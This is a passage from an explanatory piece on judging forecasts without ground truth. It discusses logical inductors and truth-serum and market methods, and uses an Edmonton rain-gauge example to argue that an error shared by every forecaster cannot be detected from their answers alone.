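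That requires the two prices to add up to a dollar, but doesn't determine how to divide the dollar between them. Proofs of related statements constrain the division somewhat, and the standard requires nothing more. A trader can make only a limited amount from one wrong price, so a logical inductor may remain wrong about a single unprovable statement forever. The algorithm is also far too slow to use as a practical forecaster.

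### An error that everyone shares

All these methods need a disagreement, whether between two forecasts, between a vote and what the voters expected, or between a price and a later proof. Suppose there is no disagreement because every newspaper, forecaster and language model relies on the Edmonton rain gauge that misses light showers. They all say 40% of October days are wet, when the real share is 50%. They also say 60% are dry, so their credences add up to 100%. Each forecaster expects the others to say 40%, the last forecast in a self-settling market is 40%, and a model gives the same answer however often someone asks it.

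In a second, imaginary Edmonton, the gauge works and 40% is correct, but people give exactly the same answers to every question as in the first. A test that uses only those answers must produce the same result in both cities, so it can't detect the mistake in the first without raising a false alarm in the second. A larger crowd, more samples or a cleverer formula would make no difference. To prove that their methods work, Prelec and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues have to assume that people's evidence would have been different if the truth had been different. In Edmonton the evidence would have been the same, so somebody has to put out a second gauge to detect the mistake.
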